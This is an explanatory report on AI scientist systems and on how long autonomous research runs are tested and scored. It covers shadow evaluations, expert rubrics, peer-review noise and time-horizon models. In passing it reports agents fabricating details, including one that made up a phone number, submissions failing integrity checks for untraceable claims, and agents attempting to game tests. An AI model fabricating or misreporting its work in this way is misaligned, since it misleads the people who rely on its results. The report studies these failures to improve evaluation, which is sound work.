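# How AI scientist systems degrade over long autonomous runs

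## What an AI scientist system does in a run

An AI scientist system is software that uses language models to carry out several or all stages of research, from the first idea to the written report. *Autonomous Research Agents*, a survey by Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), traces machines that do research back to the "Robot Scientist" of 2004, which formed hypotheses about yeast genes, tested them and interpreted the results in a closed loop. Early machines like it worked on narrow problems and kept their hypotheses in machine-readable form, while present systems take on open-ended questions, write their own code and produce manuscripts that look like a scientist's. The survey counts a system as an autonomous research agent if the system, not a person, selects the next action within at least one stage of research. This definition covers everything from tools that only propose ideas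 to full pipelines.

A run is one attempt at a research task, from the starting instruction to the final output. Runs now last hours and sometimes days, so anyone who operates an AI scientist system or reads its papers has reason to ask whether the work is as good at the end of a run as at the start.

### The model and the loop around it

A language model continues a text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, drawing each token from probabilities that depend on all the tokens before it. The model retains nothing between calls, so the text it receives in each call must include everything it needs to take into account. The context window is the maximum amount of text it can take in at once.

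An agent is a language model that acts in a loop. The model reads its instruction and writes an action, such as a piece of code or a search query. A program outside the model, called the harness, carries out the action and appends the result to the text. The model then reads the longer text and writes its next action. The harness runs this loop and gives the model its tools, memory and instructions. One pass through a task, from the assignment to the answer, is called a rollout or trajectory.

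After enough steps, the record of actions and results outgrows the context window. The harness can respond with compaction, which replaces the older parts of the record with a summary. The model then loses anything the summary omits, unless it is also in a file that the agent reopens. The harness can also let the agent start a subagent, a second agent with its own context window that does one piece of work and returns only the result. This keeps the main record short, but the main agent never sees how the subagent reached the result. A third option is to keep notes, files or a database outside the window and retrieve from them what the next step seems to need.

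All of these save space by leaving information out, so the coherence of a long run depends on what they keep. Coherence means keeping the goal, past decisions and the true state of the work consistent across the whole run. An agent has lost some coherence if it repeats an experiment it finished three hours ago or reports results on a dataset it has dropped. In *Kosmos*, the launch announcement of a system of that name, Rodriques and Hinks (2025) blame finite context for limiting how many steps earlier AI scientists could take.

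### One run from idea to review

The AI Scientist covers every stage, so it is the example here. The Tokyo company Sakana AI built it with academic partners, and *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes its two modes. In the older template mode, a person supplies working code, such as a script that trains a small language model on Shakespeare. In the later tree-search mode, the system writes its code from scratch. Both modes do only machine learning research, where the experiments run on a computer.

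One tree-search run that the team published was about shortcut learning. If the colour of a handwritten digit correlates with its value in the training images, an image classifier may learn to use the colour and ignore the shape. The system proposed slowing down learning on certain weights, the adjustable numbers inside the classifier, to see whether the classifier would rely less on the shortcut.

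A run starts with a theme that a person provides. A language model then writes proposals that resemble a paper's abstract, each with a problem, a method and an expected outcome. The system searches academic databases and discards proposals that are too close to published work. In template mode, the model also scores its own ideas from 1 to 10 for interest, novelty and feasibility.

Next, a component called the experiment progress manager plans the work in four stages. The first stage builds a basic prototype and ends once it has run. The second tunes the hyperparameters (settings fixed before training, such as the learning rate) and ends when the training curves have settled and the code has worked on at least two datasets. The third carries out the main experiments, and the fourth runs ablations, which remove or alter one component at a time to see what it contributed. The last two stages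 end when the compute budget runs out, whether or not the experiments have answered the question.

The system writes code and runs experiments together, in units called nodes. For each node, a model writes a short plan and a Python script, which an interpreter runs for up to an hour. If the script crashes, the system stores the error message and marks the node as buggy. If it finishes, the system plots the saved results and passes the plots to a vision-language model, which reads images as well as text. This model also marks the node as buggy if it finds a flaw in the plots, such as a missing legend or a misleading axis.

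The nodes form a tree, and at each iteration the system picks several to extend in parallel. With a preset probability, it picks a buggy node and tries to fix it. Otherwise, a language model chooses the most promising working node based on its metrics, training behaviour and plots, and the system tries to improve on it. In the first node of the shortcut run, the system built a dataset of colour-biased digits. In later nodes, it fixed a training crash, added datasets of face and bird photographs, and rebalanced the data splits. The run ended with ablations on settings such as the length of the warm-up period.

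At the end of each stage, a model compares the tips of the branches and keeps one node as the root for the next stage. The other branches are then no longer candidates, so the search can backtrack (abandon a failing approach and return to an earlier choice) mainly within a stage. Template mode allows even less backtracking, because the system plans at most five experiments and goes through them in order, with a coding assistant, Aider, making the code changes. The system tries to repair a crash up to four times, and each experiment has a two-hour limit.

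For the analysis, the tree search reruns experiments with different random seeds and computes means and standard deviations. After each experiment, the model writes notes in the style of a laboratory journal. Later planning and the paper the system writes both draw on these notes, so a mistaken entry can affect either one.

In the write-up stage, the system turns the notes and plots into a conference paper in LaTeX, the field's typesetting language, searches the literature for citations, and revises the draft several times. In the last stage, a separate component called the Automated Reviewer writes five independent reviews of the finished PDF, then weighs them in a sixth text and decides whether to accept or reject the paper. The Automated Reviewer is a verifier, meaning a person, program or model that checks whether an output is correct or good enough.

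Lu and colleagues tested the Automated Reviewer on papers whose acceptance decisions at a real conference were public. Its balanced accuracy, the average of its accuracy on accepted and on rejected papers, was 69% for papers from 2017 to 2024 and 66% for papers from 2025, which its underlying model could not have seen in training. Human reviewers also reached 66% in an earlier consistency experiment at a different conference, but they made different errors. They rejected about half of the papers that deserved acceptance and accepted 17% of the others. On the 2025 papers, the Automated Reviewer rejected only 17% of the accepted papers but accepted 52% of the rejected ones. It therefore errs toward acceptance, which matters when it is the last check on an unattended run.

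A run in tree-search mode typically takes from several hours to over 15 hours.

### The workshop test

Lu and colleagues also submitted three of the system's manuscripts for human review, with the organisers' consent, to a workshop on disappointing and negative results at the 2025 International Conference on Learning Representations, one of the main machine learning conferences. Reviewers knew that some of the 43 submissions came from an AI system but did not know which. One of the three manuscripts received scores of 6, 7 and 6, and its average of 6.33 was above the average acceptance threshold. The organisers said they would in all likelihood have accepted it, but the team withdrew all three, as it had decided to do in advance. The other two fell short of the standard for acceptance.

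The three papers went through a real blind review, and no person altered their text, code or ideas. But the team kept the most promising outputs at each stage, and chose these three because they fit the workshop, their code ran and correctly implemented the idea, and their formatting was correct. The one-in-three success rate therefore applies only to hand-picked runs. The workshop was also less selective than the main conference, accepting 70% of submissions compared with 32%, and the team's own reviewers judged that none of the three papers would have met the main conference's standard.

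### Other ways to divide the work

Google's Co-Scientist, introduced in February 2025 as the "AI co-scientist", generates and ranks hypotheses but does not run experiments. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng and colleagues, 2025) describes a supervisor agent that takes a scientist's research goal, queues tasks and assigns them to six kinds of specialised agents. Google DeepMind's *Co-Scientist* (2026), the announcement of its public release, groups their work into generating, debating and evolving ideas. The generating agents search the literature and propose hypotheses, which a reviewing agent criticises. A ranking agent then compares the hypotheses in pairs, using simulated debates for the leading ones, and scores them with Elo ratings, the system used in chess. Each hypothesis starts at 1200 and earns more points for beating a higher-rated one.

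In this design, the agent that improves hypotheses adds each revision as a new hypothesis and keeps the original. The revision has to win its own tournament matches, so a bad one cannot automatically replace a good original. The supervisor regularly saves the state of the whole computation to persistent memory. Later rounds take their feedback from this memory, and the system can restart from it after a failure. One agent extracts lessons from all the reviews, and the system adds them to the other agents' prompts as plain text. Across 203 research goals, hypotheses from late in a run had higher ratings than early ones, but the ratings came from the system's own tournament.

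People do the rest of the work. In a study of drugs for acute myeloid leukaemia, a clinician spent less than an hour writing the goal, experts spent about three hours choosing among the candidates, and a laboratory then tested them.

Robin, a system from the San Francisco research organisation FutureHouse, also analyses experimental data (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025). A scientist enters the name of a disease. Robin sends questions to Crow, an agent for short literature searches, lists ten mechanisms that may cause the disease, and looks for a laboratory test for each. A language model compares the resulting reports in pairs and picks one. Robin then proposes 30 existing drugs, has another agent, Falcon, write a long report on each, and ranks them. Scientists carry out the experiments, upload the data and specify the type of analysis they want. A data-analysis agent, Finch, can analyse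 the same data ten times independently, because its choices vary between attempts, and Robin looks for findings the attempts share. Robin uses these findings in its next round of proposals, and the cycle continues until a person is satisfied with a candidate.

The team tried this on dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness. The first round pointed to drugs that block an enzyme called ROCK, and the second led to ripasudil, a ROCK inhibitor that doctors in Japan already use for glaucoma. *Nature* published the Robin and Co-Scientist papers on the same day in May 2026, and according to Nature Asia, both teams stress that a scientist would always be in the loop.

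Kosmos works without human involvement between the start of a run and its final reports. It was built at Edison Scientific, a company that FutureHouse spun off in November 2025. In *Kosmos*, Mitchener, Yiu and colleagues (2025) criticize Robin for the limited context that its agents share. Kosmos addresses this with a structured world model, a shared store of findings that the system updates throughout the run. A scientist provides an objective and a dataset. In each cycle, Kosmos launches up to ten literature-search and data-analysis tasks in parallel and writes summaries of their results into the world model. It then queries the world model to choose the next cycle's tasks. When the system concludes that it has met the objective, it writes three or four reports in which every statement cites either a paper or a code notebook. The link between a claim and the code, data or log behind it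 is called the claim's provenance.

With this arrangement, no single agent's context window limits the run. A run lasts up to 12 hours and averages 166 data-analysis rollouts, 36 literature rollouts, about 42,000 lines of code and 1,500 papers. Rodriques and Hinks say a run uses tens of millions of tokens. Each agent works on one bounded task, so the run's coherence depends on the summaries and on the queries that retrieve them. A large run is not necessarily accurate, and scientists who checked a sample of statements found about four in five accurate. The 2025 version offered no way to interact with it between cycles, so nobody could intervene during a run. The team often launched several runs on the same objective because they could produce different discoveries, which also makes any single run, good or bad, weak evidence about the system.

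In 2026 the design changed again, toward the general coding agent. *How We Built Kosmos* (White, Skarlinski and colleagues, 2026) explains that language models now write code well enough to do without most of the special-purpose tools of earlier systems. The new Kosmos is one persistent agent whose only essential tool is code execution. It starts subagents for literature searches or heavy computation, and they share its file system. Scientists can talk to it while it works and change topic without opening a new conversation. Client companies can let it run continuously on their internal data. A run therefore no longer has a natural end, and the agent may have to keep an accurate record across several projects.

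White and colleagues also write that the old version "worked for days" on a prompt, while the technical paper gives a maximum of 12 hours. The two figures may describe different settings or periods. Either way, clock time is a loose measure of how much a system has to keep track of, because 200 rollouts run in parallel take much less time than 200 run in sequence and place different demands on memory.

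*The Agentic Scientist* (Ha, 2026) presents Sakana's successor to the AI Scientist, in which coding agents carry out every step, from drafting the task to writing the report, and check their own work. A controller manages several research agents in parallel and holds each stage to a written list of criteria. Ha includes the controller on the grounds that fully autonomous agents explore too narrow a range of ideas and pursue the nearest small improvement. Experiments that varied parts of the system suggested that reliability depends on the controller as well as the underlying model.

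| System | Length of a run | What passes from step to step | Who chooses the question |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist, template mode | Up to five experiments in sequence, two hours at most for each | The edited code and a journal of results | A person supplies the starting code; the system proposes the idea |
| AI Scientist, tree search | Several hours to over 15 hours | The best node of each stage, plus notes | A person names the theme; the system proposes the idea |
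| Co-Scientist | Until the supervisor agent finds that the computation has reached its end | A persistent memory, the tournament ratings and written feedback | A scientist, who can refine the goal during the run |
| Robin | Cycles with laboratory work in between, until a person is satisfied | Literature reports, rankings and findings from the data | A scientist names the disease; Robin picks the mechanism and the test |
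| Kosmos, 2025 | Up to 12 hours, about 200 rollouts | The world model | A scientist, once, at the start |
| Kosmos, 2026 | Open-ended | The world model, shared files and the conversation | A scientist, who can redirect it at any time |

### Worse with length, or poor from the start

Suppose a 15-hour run ends with a paper whose code does not implement the method the paper describes. Two different failures could produce the same paper. The agent may have understood the method and coded it correctly in the second hour, then lost a crucial condition in the ninth, when a summary left it out. Or the model may have misunderstood the method from the start, in which case it would have made the same mistake in a ten-minute task.

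Lu and colleagues list the common faults of the AI Scientist's output: underdeveloped ideas, wrong implementations of the main idea, a lack of rigour, experimental errors, duplicated figures, and inaccurate citations. A long run cannot have caused an underdeveloped idea, because the idea exists before the first experiment. It may or may not have caused a wrong implementation. In Robin, Finch calculated that ripasudil raised the cells' uptake of test particles 7.5-fold, while a human analysis of the experiment found a 1.75-fold increase. Run length is unlikely to explain the difference, because Finch started the analysis with no long history, only data and a request that a person had just uploaded.

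One way to test whether the run's history caused a fault is to give the step that went wrong to a fresh agent, with a short, correct summary of the work so far. If the fault disappears, the history caused it, and better notes or memory may help. If the fault remains, they will not help, and the system needs a more capable model or an outside check.

Long runs offer more chances to fail, so comparing failure counts in long and short runs cannot by itself show whether a system loses coherence over time. If every step succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, then all *n* steps succeed with probability *pⁿ*. At 99% per step, a 20-step run has an 82% chance of finishing without an error and a 200-step run has only a 13% chance, even though every step is equally reliable. Errors do less damage in real runs, because agents repair some of them and many steps do not affect the final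 result. More failures in long runs point to lost coherence only if later steps fail more often than the same steps would have failed early on.

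## How long research runs are tested

Testing an AI scientist system requires a task and a grader, and both are hard to choose for research. Tasks with known answers are easy to grade but are hardly research, while open questions have no answer key, so someone has to judge the work itself, which takes expertise and time. Long runs can also take days and cost thousands of dollars, so few testers can afford to repeat them. *Transect* (2026), a paper on long agent evaluations, points out that final scores from so few repetitions depend a good deal on chance.

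### Fixed metrics

Most tests of AI research give the agent a number to improve and let a program score the result, which makes them objective and easy to repeat. MLE-Bench enters agents in 75 contests from Kaggle, a website for data-science competitions. RE-Bench sets seven research-engineering problems and compares agents with human experts under time limits. PostTrainBench gives an agent a fixed time to train a small language model further, then measures how well that model answers questions.

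In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) object that tests with a fixed metric leave out much of what researchers do: choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising when to abandon a failed approach and start over. The tester has made most of these decisions before the run begins. A fixed metric probably also helps an agent stay on task during a long run, since one that has lost track of its earlier reasoning can still see whether its last change raised the score.

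Other tests compare an agent's work with finished human research. In PaperBench, for example, the agent has to replicate a published machine learning paper. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim et al., 2026) notes that this kind of grading is possible only because a person has already done the research.

A final score also gives little information about the run that produced it. *Transect* notes that it omits discarded strategies, recoveries from mistakes, unexpected behaviour and attempts to game the test. Anyone assessing whether a system loses coherence needs this information.

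### Blind peer review

Peer reviewers can judge an open-ended paper without an answer key. The AI Scientist's workshop submission and the work of Zochi, a system from the company Intology, were evaluated this way. The Association for Computational Linguistics accepted a Zochi paper at its main 2025 conference, though people helped prepare the manuscript and respond to the reviewers.

How much an acceptance proves depends on how consistent reviewers are. NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences, has measured this twice by sending the same papers to two separate committees. In 2014, the committees agreed on only about half of the papers they accepted. *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review* (Cortes and Lawrence, 2021) reports that two committees deciding at random would agree on 23.5% of accepted papers at the conference's typical acceptance rate. The 2021 result was almost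 the same as in 2014. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that when one committee accepted a paper, the other rejected it 50.6% of the time. For 24 papers, one committee was unanimously in favor of acceptance and the other unanimously in favor of rejection.

Kirgis and colleagues warn that this noise is more misleading when a developer can submit many papers and mention only the successes. If reviewers accept one in ten weak papers of some kind, a developer who submits 20 of them has an 88% chance of at least one acceptance (1 − 0.9²⁰). A reader who hears only about the acceptance learns almost nothing about a typical run.

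Reviewers also work mainly from the finished paper. NeurIPS asks them to examine the core arguments but not to verify every line, so they can easily miss that the code never ran a reported experiment.

Fujimura (2026), in *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, addresses the hidden failures by reporting every run. After 13 development runs, a coding agent chose its own question in each of five runs, and all five produced a revised paper with results that others can recompute. AI reviewers, which read only the papers, rated them at or near workshop level. AI graders are cheap enough to read every paper, but their judgment is doubtful. Evans (2026), in *Contemporary AI lacks the imagination to diverge or negate in science*, had 6,749 scientists rate AI-generated ideas and found that automated evaluators agreed only weakly with them. That study tested ratings of ideas rather than finished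 papers, which give a grader more to check.

### Shadow evaluations

Kirgis and colleagues wanted to test agents on open research questions without relying on hurried anonymous reviewers. In their "shadow evaluation", they give an agent the central question of a strong paper that is not yet public, then ask the paper's authors to review the result as they would a conference submission. The agent cannot look up the findings or have memorised them, and the reviewers have spent months on the same question.

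The team used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026. The Personas paper examines whether adjusting a language model's weights can separate, measure and control its personality traits. The agent had to produce a method, evidence on whether the traits are independent, and a test on a behaviour it had not trained for. The TabPFN paper concerns models that read a table of labelled examples and predict labels for new rows without further training. The agent had to design an alarm that goes off when new data make such a model materially less accurate. The alarm had to work without the correct labels and exploit something particular to these models.

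The team wrote the questions without hinting at promising approaches and helped set the budgets. Each agent ran Claude Opus 4.8, an Anthropic model, in OpenClaw, a harness that works with models from several companies. It had $3,000 of model credit, more credit for rented GPUs, a virtual machine and access to the open web. It could check its spending and remaining time at any point, start subagents and keep a research log. A subagent given only the PDF and a NeurIPS review form could review its drafts, as could three outside AI reviewing tools. The deadline was five days, but the team later extended it to six.

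Personas rated its agent's paper 2 ("Reject") on the six-point conference scale, and TabPFN rated its agent's paper 1 ("Strong Reject"). The TabPFN agent had tried a few signals from inside the model, found that none worked, and concluded that no such signal could work. Viet Nguyen, the author who reviewed that paper, called this conclusion "a huge leap". David Africa, who reviewed the Personas agent's paper, found the choice of traits, measures and data poorly motivated. Both reviewers found the writing hard to follow.

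Despite the rejections, the reviewers thought the agents' initial hypotheses resembled their own early ideas, and the literature reviews impressed them. The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed nearly every technical fault themselves. Before seeing any results, twelve collaborators predicted the outcome in a survey. Their median estimate of the chance of at least a weak acceptance was 30%, so the rejections were not very surprising. Nine of eleven also expected an agent to get stuck in a loop of errors it could not resolve, which did not happen.

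People intervened three times. They patched a bug in OpenClaw, extended the deadline by 24 hours after the agents handed in drafts that their own reviewer rated "Weak Reject", and asked for a more readable rewrite. The bug crashed the session, and the patch restarted the agent with a short error summary and a pointer to its project files. This happened 14 times in the TabPFN run and five times in the Personas run. The agent lost accumulated context at each restart, which matters for studying coherence. Kirgis and colleagues doubt that the restarts changed the outcome, because the two runs failed in similar ways despite the different number of restarts. With one run per question, that comparison can rule out only a large effect.

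To check whether the harness was at fault, the team repeated the TabPFN task with the same budgets, using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness. Codex gave the model its instructions again on every turn, and an outer loop restarted it with a fresh review whenever it stopped early. This agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days, with nearly 100 hours left. It found and used a real dataset in which the data had shifted, whereas the earlier agent had relied almost entirely on artificial shifts. The team still judged its experiments too small and its contribution not new. The rerun makes it less likely that the problems were specific to OpenClaw or Opus 4.8, but the model and the harness changed together, so their effects cannot be separated.

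The study consists of five runs: two pilots with the model's reasoning switched off, the two main runs, and the rerun. The graders knew that an AI had written the papers, and they had their own answers to the questions. Either could have made them harsher. One member of the core team is also an author of the TabPFN paper. Kirgis and colleagues also declare that some core members are known for thinking that runaway AI self-improvement is unlikely in the near future, and that this could have influenced the design and the reading of the logs. They published the reviews and survey answers, so others can check the verdicts, but withheld the detailed logs and the agent's paper for the question that was still unpublished.

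No human researcher attempted the same questions in six days either, so the scores compare the agents with a conference standard that the original authors took months to meet. Kirgis and colleagues reply that more time would not have helped, since both main runs ended with over half the model credit unspent and the reviewers objected to the choice of experiments, not the number. This is persuasive for these two agents, but it doesn't show how a person would have scored under the same deadline.

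### Into the Unknown

Lee and colleagues also used open questions, but had experts set the standards before any agent started. Ten scientists, nearly all current or former staff of US Department of Energy national laboratories, each took one or more of their own papers and proposed a follow-up that nobody had published. This produced 15 problems in fields such as quantum computing, plasma physics and materials science. Some require a better method, such as one that reconstructs a function from fewer measurements. About half are exploratory, such as finding how much hardware noise a quantum algorithm can tolerate before its output becomes useless.

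The agent receives the original paper with its code and data, and a specification that states the research direction, what must stay fixed, what the agent may change and what counts as success. It must submit a paper, the code behind it and the logs of its experiments. A rubric lists specific questions for checking whether the submission meets the scientist's requirements. Claude Opus 5 drafted the specifications and rubrics, and the scientists made 112 edits. In one problem, the draft required improvement on the "vast majority" of five test functions, which the scientists changed to at least four.

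The rubric items fall under three conditions. Integrity means the submission contains no fabricated or untraceable claims. Completeness means the required files and records are there. Sufficiency means the work meets the scientist's standard for success. A submission is valid only if it passes every item. Lee and colleagues also report a looser grade that requires passing at least 90% of the items under each condition.

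Nine agents attempted all 15 problems, each in its developer's harness where one existed. They had no time limit, and the testers restarted an agent up to five times if it stopped before judging its work complete. The 135 submissions took 1,943 hours in total, an average of about 14 hours each. None was valid, with 114 failing on integrity, only one complete, and none reaching sufficiency.

| Agent | Passed integrity | Integrity items passed | Direction items passed | Reached sufficiency on the looser grade |
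|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 11 of 15 | 97.8% | 83.6% | 4 of 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 4 of 15 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 3 of 15 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 of 15 | 88.7% | 74.9% | 3 of 15 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 of 15 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 2 of 15 |
| Five others | 0 of 75 | 54–65% | 44–67% | 0 of 75 |

(Direction items cover completeness and sufficiency together.)

The zero is partly due to the strict rule. Small chances of failure add up over a long checklist, as they do over a long run. A paper with a 98% chance of passing each of 50 independent items has only a 36% chance of passing them all. Some items also test record-keeping more than science. In 128 submissions, required files or records, such as a timestamped plan written before the evaluation, were inadequate. Missing records make a result harder to trust, but the result may still be right. Scientific shortfalls were less common, with 83 submissions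 missing targets that the scientist had set. Even with a tenth of the items forgiven, the best agent reached sufficiency on only four problems. The table is therefore more informative about the agents than the headline figure, and it shows large differences between them.

An automated judge, GPT-6-Astra, read each paper with its code and logs and answered every rubric question in four separate passes. An item passed if at least three of the four agreed. To check the judge, Lee and colleagues gave the original scientists anonymised papers from three of the agents and compared the scientists' criticisms with the judge's verdicts. The scientists made 41 criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. The rubrics covered all of them, and the judge agreed every time. The rubrics covered 75% of the 73 criticisms about scientific quality and impact, and the judge agreed with 64% of those. In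 one disagreement, a scientist complained that a paper cited earlier work without showing how that work had motivated the new method, but the judge had rated the same discussion as substantive.

So the judge is good at finding the faults it is instructed to look for. Because the comparison is built from criticisms, it provides less evidence about whether the judge would recognise a success, and the benchmark has no valid submission to test that on. GPT-6-Astra also graded its own work and came first, and the scientists' check included none of its papers. Its lead is therefore less certain than the finding that every agent fell short.

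In a shadow evaluation, experts can object to problems nobody anticipated, but each paper takes them days to review. Into the Unknown can grade 135 submissions because the experts did most of their work beforehand. It also gives the agent more guidance, since a scientist has already decided which direction is worth pursuing.

### A society of 936 agents

In November 2026, Ahmad, Schmidgall and 41 co-authors published *A Society of AI Scientists*, a study of what agents produce when they work alongside one another. According to Maier's *A Society of 936 AI Scientists* (2026), the experiment grew from one human-run laboratory to five and then to 35. Over twelve weeks, 936 agents wrote 936 studies, posted them to a shared server and reviewed each other's work. About two-thirds of the agents ran on Claude models. People supplied the hardware, budgets and research topics, but under the rules they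 were not to write code, debug or edit papers. Most experiments used language models small enough that others could check the results by running the code, and a ledger linked 1.92 million reported numbers to their source files.

The team compared 202 of the agents' papers with matched human preprints from the same months. Two of Google's Gemini models rated the papers on a ten-point scale, with the authors' identities hidden. The agents' papers scored about two points higher for experimental rigour and for how well their claims fit the evidence, but 0.39 points lower for novelty and 0.30 lower for significance. Times Higher Education's *Society of AI scientists' outputs 'less novel' than human work* (2026) described the agents' research as more rigorous but with far fewer new concepts.

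According to Maier, however, the agents' overall advantage came entirely from the first laboratory, which ran a structured process for replicating results. Papers from the other 34 did not differ significantly from the human ones. The judges are also a weakness because they read only text. The same study tested 21 text-only judge configurations on papers with scrambled words, and all of them failed this basic check. Text-only judges also cannot tell whether the code did what a paper describes, and a mismatch between the two was one of the reasons most submissions failed in Into the Unknown. A paper can therefore get high marks for rigour from such judges even if the underlying work has serious faults.

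A second analysis compared 125 agent studies on continual learning (training a model on new tasks without it forgetting old ones) with 166 papers on the subject from major conferences. Ninety percent of the human papers introduced something new, such as a method or benchmark, compared with 20% of the agent studies. This comparison favored the human papers because conferences had already selected them, while the agent studies had not been screened. The comparison with matched preprints is fairer, and it showed a small gap in novelty.

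*No. 036* (Torres, 2026) reports that the team released the full archive, including code, reviews and chat logs, which avoids the problem of hidden failures. But the study followed a community for twelve weeks rather than a single run. Its averages cannot show whether an agent's work got worse over the course of a study, though the archive may make it possible to check.

### What to record

A tester who keeps only the final paper cannot find out why a run failed. *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* (Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, 2026) treats systematic reading of the logs as a defining part of such tests. In an earlier trial in which an agent built and released an iPhone app, reading the logs revealed that it had made up a phone number, which no overall score would have shown. The paper also recommends having a second agent watch the run and flag anomalies as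 they happen, because some actions cause harm before anyone reads the logs.

The log should cover subagents as well as the main agent. To study coherence, researchers also need the text the model received at each call, including every summary that compaction produced. Otherwise they can't tell whether the model ignored an instruction or no longer had it in context.

Reports of long runs should record both the budget allowed and the amount spent over time. In the shadow evaluations, one model left most of its money unused, and the other ran out with most of its time remaining. Kapoor and colleagues write that on many real tasks agents continue to improve with a larger budget, so a failure at one level of spending does not establish the limit of what an agent can do.

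They accept human help with obstacles unrelated to the ability being tested, such as a failed server or a website's check that visitors are human, if the tester records when, why and how someone stepped in. Deadline extensions and requests to rewrite the paper also count as interventions. The tester also needs to record automatic restarts and what remained in the agent's context after them. Kirgis and colleagues kept the papers from before and after the readability rewrite, so readers can see what the intervention changed.

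The tester should also report pilots and abandoned runs, the model and harness versions, and the plan as it stood before the first result. If the tester saves copies of the working files at regular intervals, a fresh agent can rerun a faulty step.

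## Whether results get worse as a run gets longer

### Compounding errors

Even when every step is equally reliable, long runs fail more often than short ones. At one error per thousand steps, a run of 4,000 steps has only about a 2% chance (0.999⁴⁰⁰⁰) of finishing without an error. Some runs are this long. *Into the Unknown* (Lee et al.) reports a median of 4,409 steps for the agent that ran on Kimi K3.

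For a small error rate *e* and *n* steps, this chance, (1 − *e*)ⁿ, is very close to exp(−*ne*), so it depends only on *ne*, the expected number of errors, which is four in this example. If the agent catches and repairs 95% of its errors, an average of 0.2 remain and the chance of success rises to about 82%. If it catches 75%, an average of one remains and the chance is 37%. In this model, catching and repairing 95% of errors improves the chance of success as much as making one-twentieth as many errors.

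The calculation assumes that every step has the same error rate, that errors are independent, that a single uncaught error ruins the run, and that repairs introduce no new errors. Research often violates these assumptions. Mitchener and colleagues describe a Kosmos run on scarring of the heart muscle in which a cluster of technical faults made one genetic analysis fail but did not ruin the run. Some p-values were stored as zero, which led the system to mistake thousands of genetic variants for the leading ones. Column names then collided when it merged tables, and the data lacked values that the test needed. Kosmos moved on to another method without repairing the analysis and still singled out the protein SOD2, as a human analysis of the same data did.

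When errors cluster, the formula underestimates the share of runs without errors, because the same total number of errors falls on fewer runs. Lost coherence would instead make the error rate rise during a run, which is harder to detect. Suppose the rate climbs steadily from zero at the first step to 0.002 at the last. The expected number of errors is still four, and the chance of success is still about 2%. A tester can't distinguish this system from one with a constant rate from final results alone, and has to know when the errors happened.

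The number of steps also depends on how the harness counts them. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's runs in Into the Unknown had a median length of 19.5 hours but a median of 261 recorded steps. An error rate per step from one system is therefore of little use for predicting another system's errors.

### Time horizons and half-lives

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, measures a task's length by the time a human expert needs for it rather than by counting steps. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR's fitted curve predicts a 50% chance of success. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), by Thomas Kwa and colleagues at METR, introduced the measure and found that the horizon was doubling about every seven months. The tasks came mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program could score them all.

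In *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, Toby Ord (2025) proposed a simple explanation for how success falls with task length in these data. He suggested that an agent has a constant chance of failing for each minute a human would need to do the task. Its success rate would then decay exponentially with task length, with the 50% horizon *T* as its half-life. The agent would complete a task of length *t* with probability 2^(−*t*/*T*), so doubling the length squares the probability. For example, an agent with a 50% chance of completing one day's work would have a 25% chance of completing two days' work. The predicted chance of completing an hour's work is the same whether it is treated as one task or as six ten-minute subtasks.

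The model also predicts that horizons shrink as the required reliability rises, with the 80% horizon about a third of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon a seventh, and the 99% horizon a seventieth. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best performer in the original data, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes and an 80% horizon of 15 minutes. That ratio of about a quarter is close to the prediction, given the noise in the data. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks are chains of subtasks and that agents recover poorly from earlier mistakes.

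Ord gave up the constant rate in February 2026, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*. A new analysis of METR's data had used the Weibull distribution, which adds a parameter *k* for how the failure rate changes with task length. The success probability becomes 2^(−(*t*/*T*)^*k*). A *k* of 1 gives the constant rate, and a smaller *k* means that the rate falls as the task goes on. Every model had a *k* below 1, with most near 0.6, while humans had about 0.37. Newer models had lower failure rates overall but much the same *k*. The formula gives these success rates for agents and humans with the same 50% horizon:

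| Task length relative to the 50% horizon | Constant rate (*k* = 1) | Typical AI agent (*k* = 0.6) | Humans (*k* = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-tenth | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| Equal | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Twice | 25% | 35% | 41% |
| Four times | 6% | 20% | 31% |

A falling failure rate could mean that agents become more reliable as they work, or it could come from mixing easy and hard tasks, as Ord warned in the earlier essay. Suppose half the tasks carry a 10% risk of failure per hour and the other half carry 50%. The average risk in the first hour is 30%. Most of the attempts that survive are on the easier tasks, so the average risk falls to 24% in the second hour and 19% in the third, even though the risk for each kind of task hasn't changed.

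METR's results show that its tasks are mixed in this way. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives GPT-5 a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had varying results on the rest. The human curve has a similar problem because it pools people of different ability. The Weibull fit is therefore good evidence against a simple half-life, but weak evidence about how an agent's reliability changes during a run.

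The horizons have grown a great deal since then. METR warned on its page in May 2026 that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable because it had too few long tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months. Models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the designs useful.

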